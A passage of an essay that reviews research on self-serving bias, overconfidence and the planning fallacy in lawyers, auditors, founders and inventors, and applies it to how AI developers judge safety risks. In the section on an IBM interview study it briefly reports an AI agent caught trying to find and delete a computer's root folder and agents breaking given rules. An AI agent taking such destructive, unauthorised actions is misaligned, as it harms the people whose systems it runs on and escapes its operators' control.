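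A role can also bias people who have nobody to bargain with. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which participants took on roles in a legal case and then gave their own verdicts. They had heard that the judge had already decided the case, but not how, and that they might later help draft the opinion. Their roles still biased their verdicts, and their views of the evidence shifted to support those verdicts.

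### Warning people and making them list weaknesses

Babcock and Loewenstein also tried telling disputants about the bias. The warning changed neither the size of the bias nor the rate of settlement. The disputants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Another instruction worked better. In the 1997 experiment, 23 pairs read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. Each student had to write down the weaknesses in their own case before making a guess.

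| | No extra instruction (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Among students who considered their weaknesses, the gap was $4,676 with a standard error of $6,091, so the true gap could plausibly have been zero or as high as about $17,000. This estimate is too imprecise to establish Babcock and colleagues' conclusion that these students showed no self-serving bias. However, the drop from the first group to the second was statistically significant, and the difference in settlements also suggests that considering weaknesses reduced the bias.

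The instruction also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than they expect, and defendants that judges often award more. Some students may simply have moved their guesses in the direction the experimenters suggested. Telling students about the bias hadn't worked on its own, so the writing probably accounted for most of the effect, but the experiment didn't test the two parts separately.

Earlier research also supports exercises of this kind. Babcock and her colleagues cite experiments in which people became less overconfident after listing arguments against their own predictions. In another experiment, people stopped favoring evidence for their existing views when the experimenters told them to consider the opposite. Landeo, summarizing the litigation research, is less hopeful. She thinks the bias generally persists despite attempts to correct it and despite the litigants' own experience.

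These results suggest that a training session on motivated reasoning would do little for an AI company. It might be better to require teams to write down the best reasons for thinking a worrying result is real before they call it a test artifact. However, the students had a file that contained arguments for both sides, while an engineer can list only the reasons she knows about. She may miss the decisive one because it is in a log that nobody has opened.

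### Experience and professional training

Babcock and her colleagues doubted that experience would make professionals much less biased than students. A lawyer would first have to notice that her predictions were too hopeful, which would probably take many disappointing trials, and she could blame each result on an unfair judge. Even then she would have to correct for the bias, which the students who were warned about it had not managed to do.

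Field evidence is consistent with this. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein review their study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, whose negotiators had real contracts at stake. The researchers asked each side which other school districts were a fair comparison, and report the same self-serving bias in judgments of fairness. Autor's slides list the obvious objections that the negotiators may have answered strategically, that other differences between the two sides may have affected their choices, and that nobody assigned the jobs at random.

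AI developers also have to choose what to compare a new model with. A team may judge the model's rate of deceptive answers against that of the company's previous model, that of a competitor's model, or a fixed limit. Each comparison is defensible, and the new model may look safe by one and dangerous by another.

Legal training does not seem to remove the effect either. Earlier studies found that lawyers and law students are on average overconfident and self-serving when they represent a client. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 American law students to represent one side or the other in an injury case to test whether people with a strong desire for clear answers are more susceptible to these biases. This question matters for AI staff too, since logs from an AI agent are often ambiguous and a release decision requires a yes or a no.

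### Auditors who work for the company they audit

Unlike lawyers, auditors are supposed to be neutral, even though they work for the companies whose books they check. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five short cases. In each, a hypothetical company had proposed an accounting treatment that the rules neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbade. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into the company.

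Nine participants asked the researchers to exclude their answers. Among the remaining auditors, those working for the company approved its accounting in 29 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations also favored the company when it was their client, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The auditors had worked in the profession for an average of five years, and neither age nor experience affected the results. They had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice. No real client would see their answers. A client that can take its business elsewhere might have more influence, although an auditor working for one also has a reputation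 to lose.

The experiment had no group without a client, so we can't tell which of the two figures is closer to an unbiased judgment. Auditors working for an investor may have been too strict, because investors lose money on companies with inflated accounts. The choice of client still changed the auditors' verdicts, which is a concern for anyone who relies on them.

### Whether the bias survives payment for accuracy

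An auditor who approves doubtful accounts may believe they are sound, or may only want to please the client. Moore and his colleagues ran two further experiments, reported in the same 2010 paper, to find out which. Each experiment had 112 paid participants from the Pittsburgh area, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company called E-Settle, and the buyer and seller then negotiated its price.

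The agents gave their principals public advice, which naturally favored the side they worked for. They also wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and were told to be as impartial as they could. An agent earned an extra $3 if this figure came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of eight professors. If agents were only pretending in public, their private valuations should not have favored their side.

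| Agent's role | Private valuation | Agent's own estimate of how far the role had moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, for the seller | $17.6 million | $0.89 million upward |
| Second experiment, for the buyer | $9.8 million | $0.13 million downward |
| Third experiment, for the seller | $16.5 million | $1.14 million upward |
| Third experiment, for the buyer | $11.3 million | $0.61 million downward |

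The private valuations remained far apart, so paying for accuracy did not eliminate the bias. Moore and colleagues took this to mean that the agents believed their own figures. This supports biased belief over strategic misrepresentation as the explanation. But the reward was only $3, and agents might have corrected their figures more carefully for a larger reward.

The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. When the experimenters offered a larger payment for a valuation within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, 57 percent of the agents in the third experiment took the bet, but only 25 percent of all agents' valuations were that close. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), offers a theory of how this happens during a career, called "moral seduction", and argues that professionals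 are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. The agents had read their principals' valuations before writing their own, and in the second experiment the two were strongly correlated (0.63). The agent's role still had a significant effect after the researchers controlled for the principal's figure, so anchoring on that number can't easily explain the whole difference. But agents may have anchored on their own arguments. Someone who has just spent half an hour explaining why a company is valuable has those reasons fresh in mind when asked for a neutral view.

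### Money and loyalty

The second experiment also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a fixed $9, some received more when their principal got a better price, and some depended on the principal for a bonus of up to $10, much as an accounting firm depends on its client for next year's contract. The researchers expected the agents with more money at stake to be more biased in private, but found no significant difference. Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, although they gained nothing from the sale.

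In the third experiment, every agent received $9, and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their principals. Some never met them, some sat beside them and only exchanged papers, and some first spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns and hobbies. Closeness made no significant difference to the agents' bias either. Agents who never met their principals appeared somewhat less biased (an average of $1.39 million, compared with $3.52 million for the others), but a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

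Working for someone was apparently enough to bias the agents' judgment. This would explain how a safety researcher on a fixed salary, with no shares in her company, could still interpret a log in the company's favor. It would also mean that companies can't remove the bias just by changing how they pay reviewers. But the experiments provide little evidence about employees whose shares may be worth millions after a successful release. The agents had only a few dollars at stake, and with 56 agents divided among six combinations of role and pay, the researchers could have missed a sizable effect of money.

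The result also fits the economic experiment on belief updating in the previous section, in which a financial interest alone produced no bias. Participants in that experiment had no client or cause, whereas the E-Settle agents had a side and an ambiguous file to interpret. AI staff usually have a financial interest, a side, and evidence that they can interpret in several ways.

### Comparing experts by employer

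Outside the laboratory, people choose their employers. Suppose a survey finds that toxicologists at chemical companies rate a pesticide as safer than university toxicologists do. The companies' money may have affected their judgment. But the difference could also appear without anyone changing their mind, if toxicologists who already thought such chemicals were safe were more likely to take jobs at chemical companies.

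Suppose half of 1,000 new toxicologists put the chance that a pesticide causes serious harm at 20 percent, and the other half put it at 4 percent. A quarter of the first group and three quarters of the second take jobs in industry, and the rest go to universities. The average estimate is then 8 percent among the 500 in industry and 16 percent among the 500 at universities. A survey would find the industry scientists half as worried as the academics, even though nobody's estimate changed after they took the job.

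Spamann (2024) notes that practicing lawyers' predictions about their own cases favor their side, but that these lawyers also chose which side to work for. A lawyer may take a case because she thinks it is strong. If several lawyers assess the same claim and make honest mistakes in both directions, the one who overestimates it is the most likely to accept it. Her prediction will then be too optimistic even if she never wanted the claim to be strong.

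Experts with different employers may also know different things. A company toxicologist may have seen unpublished animal studies that justify her confidence, while a government scientist may have read injury reports that the company never received. In the motorcycle and E-Settle experiments, both sides read the same file, so any difference in their judgments came from the role. In a survey that compares experts by employer, a difference could also come from the different evidence each group has seen. A company expert's additional information isn't necessarily neutral, because the company's own staff decided which studies to run.

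The same three explanations would apply if a survey found that AI researchers at companies gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk than researchers at universities. People who consider the technology too dangerous may refuse to work on it, and some worried staff leave. Company researchers have seen models and test results that outsiders have not. Their salaries, shares and colleagues may also affect how they interpret what they see.

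Selection could also hide a bias. Some people join AI companies because they are worried about the technology and hope to make it safer. If they arrived with higher risk estimates than their academic colleagues and the job then lowered those estimates, a survey might find no difference between the two groups, and readers would wrongly conclude that the job had no effect. Asking the same people for estimates before they start work and again a year later would help, but it couldn't separate bias from learning, because a year inside a company provides both new evidence and new motives.

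A better way to test the effect of a professional stake is to change the stake and keep the question the same. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflicts of Interest* describes how Loewenstein came to study doctors after hearing objections to a hospital's new conflict-of-interest rules. He wondered whether the objections would sound as ridiculous if the rules appeared to concern a different field. His team found that physicians showed a motivated bias about rules for their own profession, and that financial planners showed a similar but stronger bias.

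Researchers could run a similar study with AI staff by showing everyone the same log and telling each person, at random, that it came from their own company's model or from a competitor's. If staff called the behavior a bug more often when they thought the model was their company's, selection could not explain the difference, because both groups would contain the same kinds of people. Prior knowledge could still explain it, since engineers may have good reasons to trust a model they have tested, so researchers would need to ask beforehand how reliable each person considers the two companies' models.

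### What AI developers work on and what they set aside

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on AI developers, though on a different question. Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents for customers or employees. AI agents use a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps, often with access to files and other software. The developers worked on different product teams, in areas such as customer support and information technology, and all had tried to address risks in their products.

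Before the interview, each developer chose the principles, such as privacy or reliability, that caused the most concern for their product, and rated how relevant various risks were. In the interview, which lasted about an hour, the researchers asked the developer to rank five of the relevant risks, picked at random, and explain the order. For one risk that their team had tried to reduce, the developer also traced the causes, the consequences and the safeguards against each.

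Many of the developers' worries were practical. Nineteen mentioned inaccurate models, whose errors can build up over a long task. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of personal data or intellectual property. Eight worried that an agent would break the rules it was given. One of them said the central risk was that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints." A security team had caught another developer's agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all of its files.

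The developers gave less attention to end users' privacy and to wider social effects such as lost jobs. One developer did prioritize the exposure of ID numbers, because clients always asked about it. Another postponed work on the risk that an agent would exploit users' trust, because that work belonged much later on the product's schedule.

| Consideration | Developers who raised it | Usual effect on the work |
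|---|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's work | 14 | Raised a risk's priority |
| Users' trust and willingness to use the product | 13 | Raised it |
| Severity of failures after release | 12 | Raised it |
| Legal and regulatory penalties | 11 | Raised it |
| Engineering cost of a safeguard | 22 | Delayed or discouraged the safeguard |
| Part of the system belonged to another team | 15 | Left the risk to someone else |
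| Safeguard would make the agent less useful | 12 | Delayed or discouraged it |
| Competing business priorities | 10 | Delayed it |
| Lack of time | 9 | Delayed it |

These numbers count the developers who brought up each subject, so we can't use them to estimate how many would have agreed if asked directly. The participants all worked at one company, and three of the researchers who analyzed the transcripts were IBM employees at the time. To limit the influence of that connection, they developed their categories in discussion with colleagues outside the company. Most of the products were ordinary business tools. A developer of a customer support agent has little reason to consider whether the model is hiding its aims, while staff at a company that trains the most capable models may have to.

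### Low priority and biased belief

The IBM interviews mainly show what developers chose to work on. Suppose two of them rank job losses last. The first thinks her product will probably replace hundreds of workers but considers this a matter for management. The second thinks his will replace nobody, partly because he would hate to be responsible. Only the second has a biased belief, although both gave the same ranking. The first needs a manager who gives her time and responsibility for the problem, since more evidence would not change what she does. The second needs someone to challenge his forecast.

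Some of the developers' explanations do concern beliefs. Fourteen developers based their rankings partly on how robust they considered their systems. One gave low priority to errors in which an agent calls the wrong function or invents one because, he said, his team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models." This could be wishful thinking or an accurate description of a well-tested product. The interview contains no failure rate to compare it with.

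Lee and colleagues also found that developers tended to give higher priority to risks that nobody knew how to control, which counts somewhat against wishful thinking. One developer ranked leaks of proprietary data highly because an agent could leak information in unpredictable ways and nobody fully understood how to prevent it. A developer protecting a hopeful view of the product might be expected to dismiss such a risk, since admitting it means acknowledging a problem without a ready solution.

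The developers' limited awareness of wider harms has other explanations. Nine described agents as too new for their organization to have established practices or expertise, and one of these said there were "zero resources available". Eight had trouble separating realistic uses from hype. People in this situation can overlook a danger without wanting to.

To measure biased belief, the researchers would have needed to ask for forecasts as well as rankings. Each developer could estimate, for example, how many of the next 1,000 tasks would end in an unauthorized action. Developers on another team could make the same estimate from the same test data, and the company could later count the unauthorized actions. If the estimates from the product's own developers were consistently too low and the outsiders' were not, a stake in the product would be a plausible cause. If both groups were equally wrong,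 the problem would more likely be the tests.

Giving a risk low priority can also create false confidence over time. A team that spends no time testing whether its agent exploits users' trust will find no examples of it. After a year without any reported cases, the developers may sincerely conclude that the risk is small, although they have learned almost nothing about it. They can reach this conclusion without misreading any evidence, because they decided which evidence to collect when they set the schedule months earlier.

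## Founders and inventors who overrate their chances

Research on new businesses provides forecasts that can be compared with results, which the IBM interviews did not. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 American members of a national small-business association who had recently become business owners, most by starting or buying a firm. The median owner had been in business for a year and worked at least 60 hours a week, and about half had invested $20,000 or more, so they had good reason to judge their prospects carefully.

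### What new owners expected

The owners rated the odds of success for their own business, and then for "any business like yours", on a scale from 0 to 10 chances in 10.

| Odds of success | Own business | Any similar business |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| Owners who answered 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Owners who answered 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

Sixty-eight percent of the owners surveyed gave their own business better odds than similar ones, and only 5 percent gave it worse. Any one owner may have been right, but the group was almost certainly too optimistic, unless the survey happened to reach unusually able owners.

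Better-prepared owners were hardly more confident than the rest. Earlier studies had linked success to factors such as having partners, a college education, relevant experience and more starting capital. Cooper and his colleagues tested nine such factors, which together explained only 1 percent of the variation in how owners rated their own chances. Owners who had just started were also as confident as those who had lasted 16 months or more. These results count against the idea that confident owners knew something good about their own firms, but not decisively. The research behind the nine factors was patchy, and some of them may predict success poorly.

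According to the survival studies that Cooper and colleagues reviewed, between 34 and 50 percent of businesses closed or changed hands within two years, and between 50 and 71 percent within five. Comparing these figures with the owners' average forecast of 81 percent somewhat overstates their optimism, because some businesses change hands when a successful owner sells at a profit, and because the owners surveyed had already survived some of the riskiest months. On the most favorable figures, 66 of every 100 businesses lasted two years and 50 lasted five, so a business that had lasted two years had a 76 percent chance of lasting five. A large government study from the 1950s gives only about 54 percent for a similar period. Most of the owners had not yet lasted two years, so their true odds were somewhat lower. If success means still owning the business after about five years, the owners overestimated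 their chances by at least 5 points on the first set of figures and 27 on the second.

*Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014), a review of why people start companies, cites later research that used a more exact target, $10 million in sales. That research found that American entrepreneurs overestimate their chances of reaching this figure more than fivefold.

Cooper and his colleagues thought the owners' commitment might explain their confidence. People tend to rate an option more highly once they have chosen it, as researchers have seen in job seekers and in people betting on horses, and everyone in the survey had already chosen to go into business. If that is the explanation, some of the owners' confidence came from starting the business and can't have been their reason for starting it. An AI company would then get a more honest risk estimate by asking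 its staff before it commits to a release date than by asking afterward.

### Inventors who were told to stop

In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (2007), Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza studied Canadian inventors who had paid for an expert assessment from a center that grew out of the University of Waterloo and were advised to give up. After this advice, 29 percent kept spending money and 51 percent kept spending time. Follow-up data showed that the extra effort had little or no value. These inventors are a closer parallel to a team with a worrying test result than a shopkeeper in her first year is, since she may not have had any bad news yet.

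The advice was apparently very good. LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a study guide to Daniel Kahneman's book, reports that none of 411 inventions with the center's two lowest grades became a commercial success. This somewhat overstates how good the advice was, since an invention can't succeed once its inventor has abandoned it. But the guide also says that 47 percent of these inventors carried on. If that means about 193 of the 411, all of whom failed, the true success rate for those who persisted was probably below 2 percent.

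The researchers surveyed 820 inventors, along with 300 other Canadians for comparison. To measure overconfidence, they compared people's predicted scores on a general-knowledge test with their actual scores. They measured optimism as a general expectation that good things will happen. Inventors scored higher than the comparison group on both traits. Optimism predicted which inventors would persist, but overconfidence had no significant effect. After being advised to stop, optimists spent 166 percent more than pessimists.

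Overconfidence may still do harm. Åstebro and colleagues acknowledge that studies of founders mostly measure confidence in areas unrelated to the business. An inventor may know exactly how good she is at trivia and still greatly overrate the folding bicycle she designed. Asking inventors to predict how well their own prototypes would perform might have given a different result.

Inventors who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. The researchers treat this as a sunk-cost bias, in which people continue with a project because of what they have already put into it. But a wealthy inventor, or one whose machine needs expensive parts, will spend more both before and after the advice even without bias. In *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, a master's thesis on inventors who sought advice from a Canadian agency, Adomdza (2004) similarly found that the longer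 people had worked on an invention, the more they discounted the experts' advice. He also found that the illusion of control made inventors more likely to continue.

Some inventors may have persisted because they enjoyed tinkering, even though they accepted that their invention would never sell. This could explain why more people kept spending time than money, but it is less convincing for those who spent thousands of dollars.

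The inventors had asked and paid for advice from an organization whose record they could check. An AI company has an easier excuse for ignoring a warning from outside testers, because nobody has a comparable record of predicting which models will cause a catastrophe. The finding on traits also suggests that hiring people who judge their own knowledge accurately isn't enough to protect a company, since they may still be optimists.

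There is less evidence about managers who decide whether to launch a product. Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, cite a 2003 field study of computer firms by Simon and Houghton as evidence that overconfidence leads companies to introduce overly risky products. Launching a product at a computer firm is closer to releasing an AI system than an independent inventor's work is. But a field study doesn't assign managers their level of confidence, so the link could also arise because bold firms both hire confident people and prefer risky products.

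### Entering a market that is already too full

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested overconfidence with real money in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Students at two American universities decided whether to enter a "market" in which their payment depended on how they ranked among the other entrants. Ranks were random in one condition, while in the other, students knew their ranks would depend on their scores in a trivia quiz.

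Suppose the top three entrants win $20 each and every other entrant loses $10. If nine people enter, the gains and losses cancel out. If twelve enter, the group loses $30 in total. A student who thinks she is as likely as anyone else to finish in the top three should stay out if she expects more than nine entrants. She should enter anyway if she is sure she is one of the best three.

Significantly more students entered the market when ranks depended on skill than when chance set them. A taste for gambling can't easily explain this, because the students could gamble in both cases. They hadn't overlooked the competition either, since they correctly predicted that too many people would enter the skill-based market. As Cain and colleagues describe it, the students expected the other entrants to lose money but expected to make a profit themselves, a mistake known as overplacement.

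A later study of Chinese entrepreneurs makes this explanation less certain. Holm, Opper and Nee gave a similar task to 700 heads of firms and 200 other people. Åstebro and colleagues report that the entrepreneurs were more willing to enter contests of skill but did not, on average, overestimate how they ranked against others. The entrepreneurs may have entered because they liked competing.

### Why hard tasks change the kind of overconfidence

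Moore and Healy showed in 2008 that overestimation and overplacement can move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but rank themselves too low against others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their performance but rank themselves too high.

This can happen without wishful thinking. Imagine a student who expects about 5 out of 10 on most quizzes and takes one so hard that everyone gets 2. She can tell it went badly, so she guesses 3 for herself. She knows less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, at 4. She has overestimated her own score by a point, but she also thinks she is a point below average when she is exactly average. If everyone gets 8 on an easy quiz, she might guess 7 for herself and 6 for the others, underestimating her score while thinking she is better than average.

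Cain and colleagues tested which of the two errors leads people to enter a competition. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, then asked them to choose which quiz to compete on. For half of the participants, the easy quiz had a $90 prize and the hard quiz a $45 prize. For the other half, the prizes were reversed. The higher people scored relative to the other entrants, the better their chance of winning.

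| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 6.96 | 3.61 |
| Average guess of own score | 5.86 | 4.60 |
| Error in placing oneself against others | 0.30 points too high | 0.12 points too low |
| People who chose to compete on it | 107 | 53 |
| Average expected winnings | $2.52 | $5.09 |

Two thirds of the participants chose the easy quiz, although it was worth about half as much to those who entered. Of the 107 who chose it, 74 would have had higher expected winnings on the hard one. Participants overrated their scores by about a point on the hard quiz, so if overestimation drove entry, most people should have chosen that one. Most instead chose the easy quiz, where they overrated their rank.

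The errors in placement were small, however, and a second measure of where people thought they stood showed no significant difference between the quizzes. Participants may also have preferred the easy quiz for simpler reasons, such as remembering that they had done well on it. Cain and colleagues report some support from outside the laboratory, where entry rates across industries correlated with how easy people thought it was to compete in them.

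### Judging a risk with no precedent

Keeping control of an AI system more capable than any before it is presumably hard, and the quiz results suggest that developers would therefore overestimate their ability to do it. If control turned out to be easy, the same tendency would make them too worried. Just as the student's guesses moved toward her usual score, a developer's estimate of the difficulty may move toward that of the ordinary bugs she is used to.

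Hard tasks should make people rank themselves too low against others, but founders choose their field. Cain and colleagues expect people to enter a difficult market if they believe, sometimes correctly, that they are better at it than most. A founder might therefore consider advanced AI very dangerous in general and still think her own company is the most careful. She might even start the company to keep a more reckless competitor from building advanced AI first. If five founders think this way, all five enter the race, and at most one can be right about being the most careful. They could also enter while predicting that there would be too many entrants, as the students did in the market-entry experiment.

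Overprecision, or being too sure of an estimate, may be the most natural error in judging the risk of something that has never happened. With no past cases to count, any estimate should span a wide range. A founder who puts the risk between 1 and 2 percent has much less reason to pay for more tests than one who puts it between 0.1 and 30 percent. Herz, Schunk and Zehnder found something similar in an experiment that Åstebro and colleagues describe, in which students and managers ran a virtual ice cream stand. Those who were too sure of their answers on a separate trivia test experimented less with the stand and made less profit.

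Overprecision can accompany pessimism as well as optimism, since someone can also be wrongly certain that AI will end in disaster. It can explain why a founder stops looking for evidence, but only optimism or another directional bias can explain why she underestimates the risk. The inventors fit this account reasonably well, since the optimists were the ones who persisted.

These experiments used quizzes with a known range of scores and quick results. Nobody has yet shown which kind of overconfidence dominates when the outcome has no precedent, and the answer would affect what a company should do. Comparing its safety record with other companies' records might correct overplacement, but would not correct a mistake they all share, such as overestimating how well anyone can control the technology.

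### Bravado, long shots and selection

Founders may not believe what they tell a survey. The owners Cooper and his colleagues surveyed gained nothing by being accurate, and those who answered 10 in 10 may have meant only that they were determined to make the business work. They may also have been used to sounding certain with lenders and customers. If so, the 33 percent figure is a poor measure of what owners believed.

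The objection applies less to the inventors, who spent their own money, and the students, who risked theirs. Some evidence also suggests that founders act on their forecasts. Åstebro and colleagues describe a study of French entrepreneurs by Landier and Thesmar, in which those whose expectations exceeded their later results had used more short-term debt, a risky choice for someone who privately expects trouble. The study isn't conclusive, because the debt may have contributed to the poor results.

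Another objection is that a small chance of an enormous payoff can make a likely failure worth risking. In *The Return to Independent Invention*, Åstebro (2003) examined 1,091 inventions and found that only 7 to 9 percent reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60 percent lost money, but six earned returns above 1,400 percent. According to the paper, an investor in all 1,091 inventions would have earned an average of 11.4 percent before tax, more than the return on a risk-free investment but less than the long-run return on early-stage venture capital funds.

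Startups with venture capital show the same pattern on a larger scale. Hall and Woodward found that the founders' shares ended up worthless in almost three quarters of them, while a few huge successes raised the average to $5.8 million. They calculated that a person with a normal dislike of risk should turn this gamble down. Founders might accept it because they dislike risk less than other people, but Åstebro and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. When experimenters offered real gambles to the Chinese entrepreneurs and the comparison group, the two groups made similar choices.

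Optimism and a liking for long shots may sometimes be the same thing. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Skewness seeking* (Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto, 2015), students and executives chose between lotteries and took more risk when there was a small chance of a large prize. They knew the odds, so they couldn't have overestimated their own skill, and the researchers found no sign that they loved risk for its own sake. The researchers attribute the choices to general optimism, meaning that people acted as if the good outcome were more likely than they knew it to be.

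*Entrepreneurs Seeking Gains* more directly supports the view that inventors are sensible. Using a center's assessments of inventions' economic potential, the study found that inventors' decisions to bring a product to market, and later to keep making it, were consistent with seeking profit and avoiding risk. This is compatible with the study of persistence, because most inventors can respond sensibly to their prospects while a minority keeps spending after a clear warning.

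The long-shot argument can explain why people start companies, but not what they say about their chances. Someone who knowingly takes a one-in-ten gamble should put her chances at one in ten. If she says ten in ten, she is either boasting or mistaken.

Founders are also a selected group. Nesta's *Optimism and entrepreneurship a double edged sword* suggests that optimistic people may be more likely to start businesses. If so, founders are like the lawyer who tends to accept the cases she has overestimated.

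Some studies have measured optimism in ways that a stake in the business is unlikely to affect. Dawson and colleagues used British survey data to compare employees' earnings forecasts with their actual earnings, then followed those who became self-employed. The optimists earned less as entrepreneurs than the pessimists did. Their optimism came before the business, so the business can't have caused it. Puri and Robinson found that people who overestimated their life expectancy relative to actuarial tables were more likely to be entrepreneurs.

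However, optimists are sometimes more accurate than other people. In Swedish surveys, entrepreneurs were more hopeful than others about the national economy and their forecasts had smaller errors, which suggests that the others were too gloomy. An AI founder who is more hopeful than the public about her technology could likewise be closer to the truth.

If AI companies are optimistic mainly because optimists start them, changing how they pay their leaders won't make them much more cautious. It would probably help more to give some authority over releases to people who never wanted to start an AI company, such as outside reviewers. Cooper and his colleagues similarly advised small-business owners to consult board members, accountants and lawyers who could judge the business with more detachment.

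### When other people bear the loss

Most of these founders and inventors risked mainly their own money and time, and others sometimes benefited from their failures. Marsden (2016), in *Ideas Aren't Everything*, defends stubborn inventors for this reason. Otto Lilienthal died after crashing one of his gliders, and the Wright brothers cited his last flight as their inspiration. Optimism may also help a shopkeeper work the long hours that keep her business open. A society can therefore gain from founders who overrate their chances, even if many of them lose their savings.

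A dangerous AI system could reverse this arrangement, because the company would keep most of the profit from a good outcome while outsiders suffered most of the harm from a bad one. The long-shot argument would also be less convincing, because it justifies accepting a likely small loss for an unlikely large gain, whereas a developer who accepts a small risk of catastrophe is risking a very large loss for a likely gain.

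Suppose a release will earn a company $2 billion if it goes well. If it goes badly, the company will lose $1 billion and outsiders will lose $50 billion. The true chance of the bad outcome is 10 percent.

| Risk the developer believes in | Losses the developer counts | Expected value as the developer sees it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | The company's only | Gain of $1.7 billion | Release |
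| 3% (too optimistic) | Everyone's | Gain of about $0.4 billion | Release |
| 10% (correct) | Everyone's | Loss of $3.3 billion | Hold back |

The first developer has no bias about the risk, and the second has no selfish motive. A law that made the company pay for all the damage would stop the first developer, provided the company could afford to pay, but not the second, who already counts those losses but thinks they are unlikely. A more accurate estimate of the risk would stop only the second.

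Small errors also matter more when the possible harm is this large. If the developer counts only the company's losses, the release looks worthwhile at any risk below about 67 percent, so even strong optimism would rarely change the decision. Counting everyone's losses lowers the limit to just under 4 percent. An optimist who mistakes a 6 percent risk for 3 percent would then wrongly go ahead with the release, although a three-point error would hardly matter to someone opening a restaurant.

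Making developers share the danger would give them a reason to be careful, but it might not correct their beliefs. The new owners had their savings at stake and were still too hopeful. OceanGate's founder died in 2023 aboard the company's submersible.

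## Schedule and productivity forecasts by software developers

Researchers can check schedules for optimism sooner than business forecasts, because the predicted date soon arrives. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their nearly finished honors theses. On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days but took 55.5. These averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the real gap was probably larger.

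The researchers also asked when the students would finish if everything went as poorly as possible. The average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met even that date. Students who predicted a later date did generally finish later (a correlation of 0.77), so a supervisor who knew how late students usually were could have corrected for most of the error.

### How people picture the task ahead

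Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, attributed it to how people make forecasts. A person who takes an "inside view" works out the steps of the task at hand, while one who takes an "outside view" looks at how long similar tasks took.

Buehler and colleagues recorded 78 students thinking aloud as they predicted when they would finish a school project. Plans for the project made up 71 percent of their thoughts, possible obstacles 3 percent, and past problems 1 percent. One student planned to start on Tuesday, get as much done as possible and finish the rest on Wednesday.

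The students then explained one time they had finished late and one time a friend had. Judges rated the students' reasons for their own lateness as more temporary and more specific to that project than their reasons for the friend's. The paper gives the example of an academic who never finishes the work she takes home at weekends. She blames a visit from her in-laws, so she can expect to finish everything on a weekend when they are away. An AI team could likewise blame a late safety evaluation on a server failure that is unlikely to happen again, although the next delay will probably have another cause.

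This evidence is limited, partly because the students chose which delays to describe and may have picked unusual ones. Students who mentioned the past while forecasting were also no more accurate than the rest, but so few mentioned it that the comparison is weak.

A further experiment tested the explanation directly. Students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Some first recalled when they had finished similar assignments, which was typically about a day before the deadline. Others also worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed the same pattern, and described how that might happen. In a separate study, outsiders predicted when students in the control group would finish.

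| Who made the forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days | Tutorials finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no extra instruction | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Students who also linked the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Outsiders predicting for the students with no extra instruction | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68% |

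Recalling the past barely changed the students' forecasts. Linking the past to the present task removed the optimistic bias, but the errors were as large as before because some students now overestimated how long they would take. The outsiders overestimated the time needed by an average of 1.7 days and were no more accurate than the students.

An outside reviewer may therefore be useful to an AI company even if her forecasts are no more accurate than the team's. If finishing a safety evaluation late does more harm than finishing early, a forecast that is too long is better than one that is too short by the same amount. But the reviewer may not know which test will cause the delay.

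### Whether wanting to finish early makes the forecast worse

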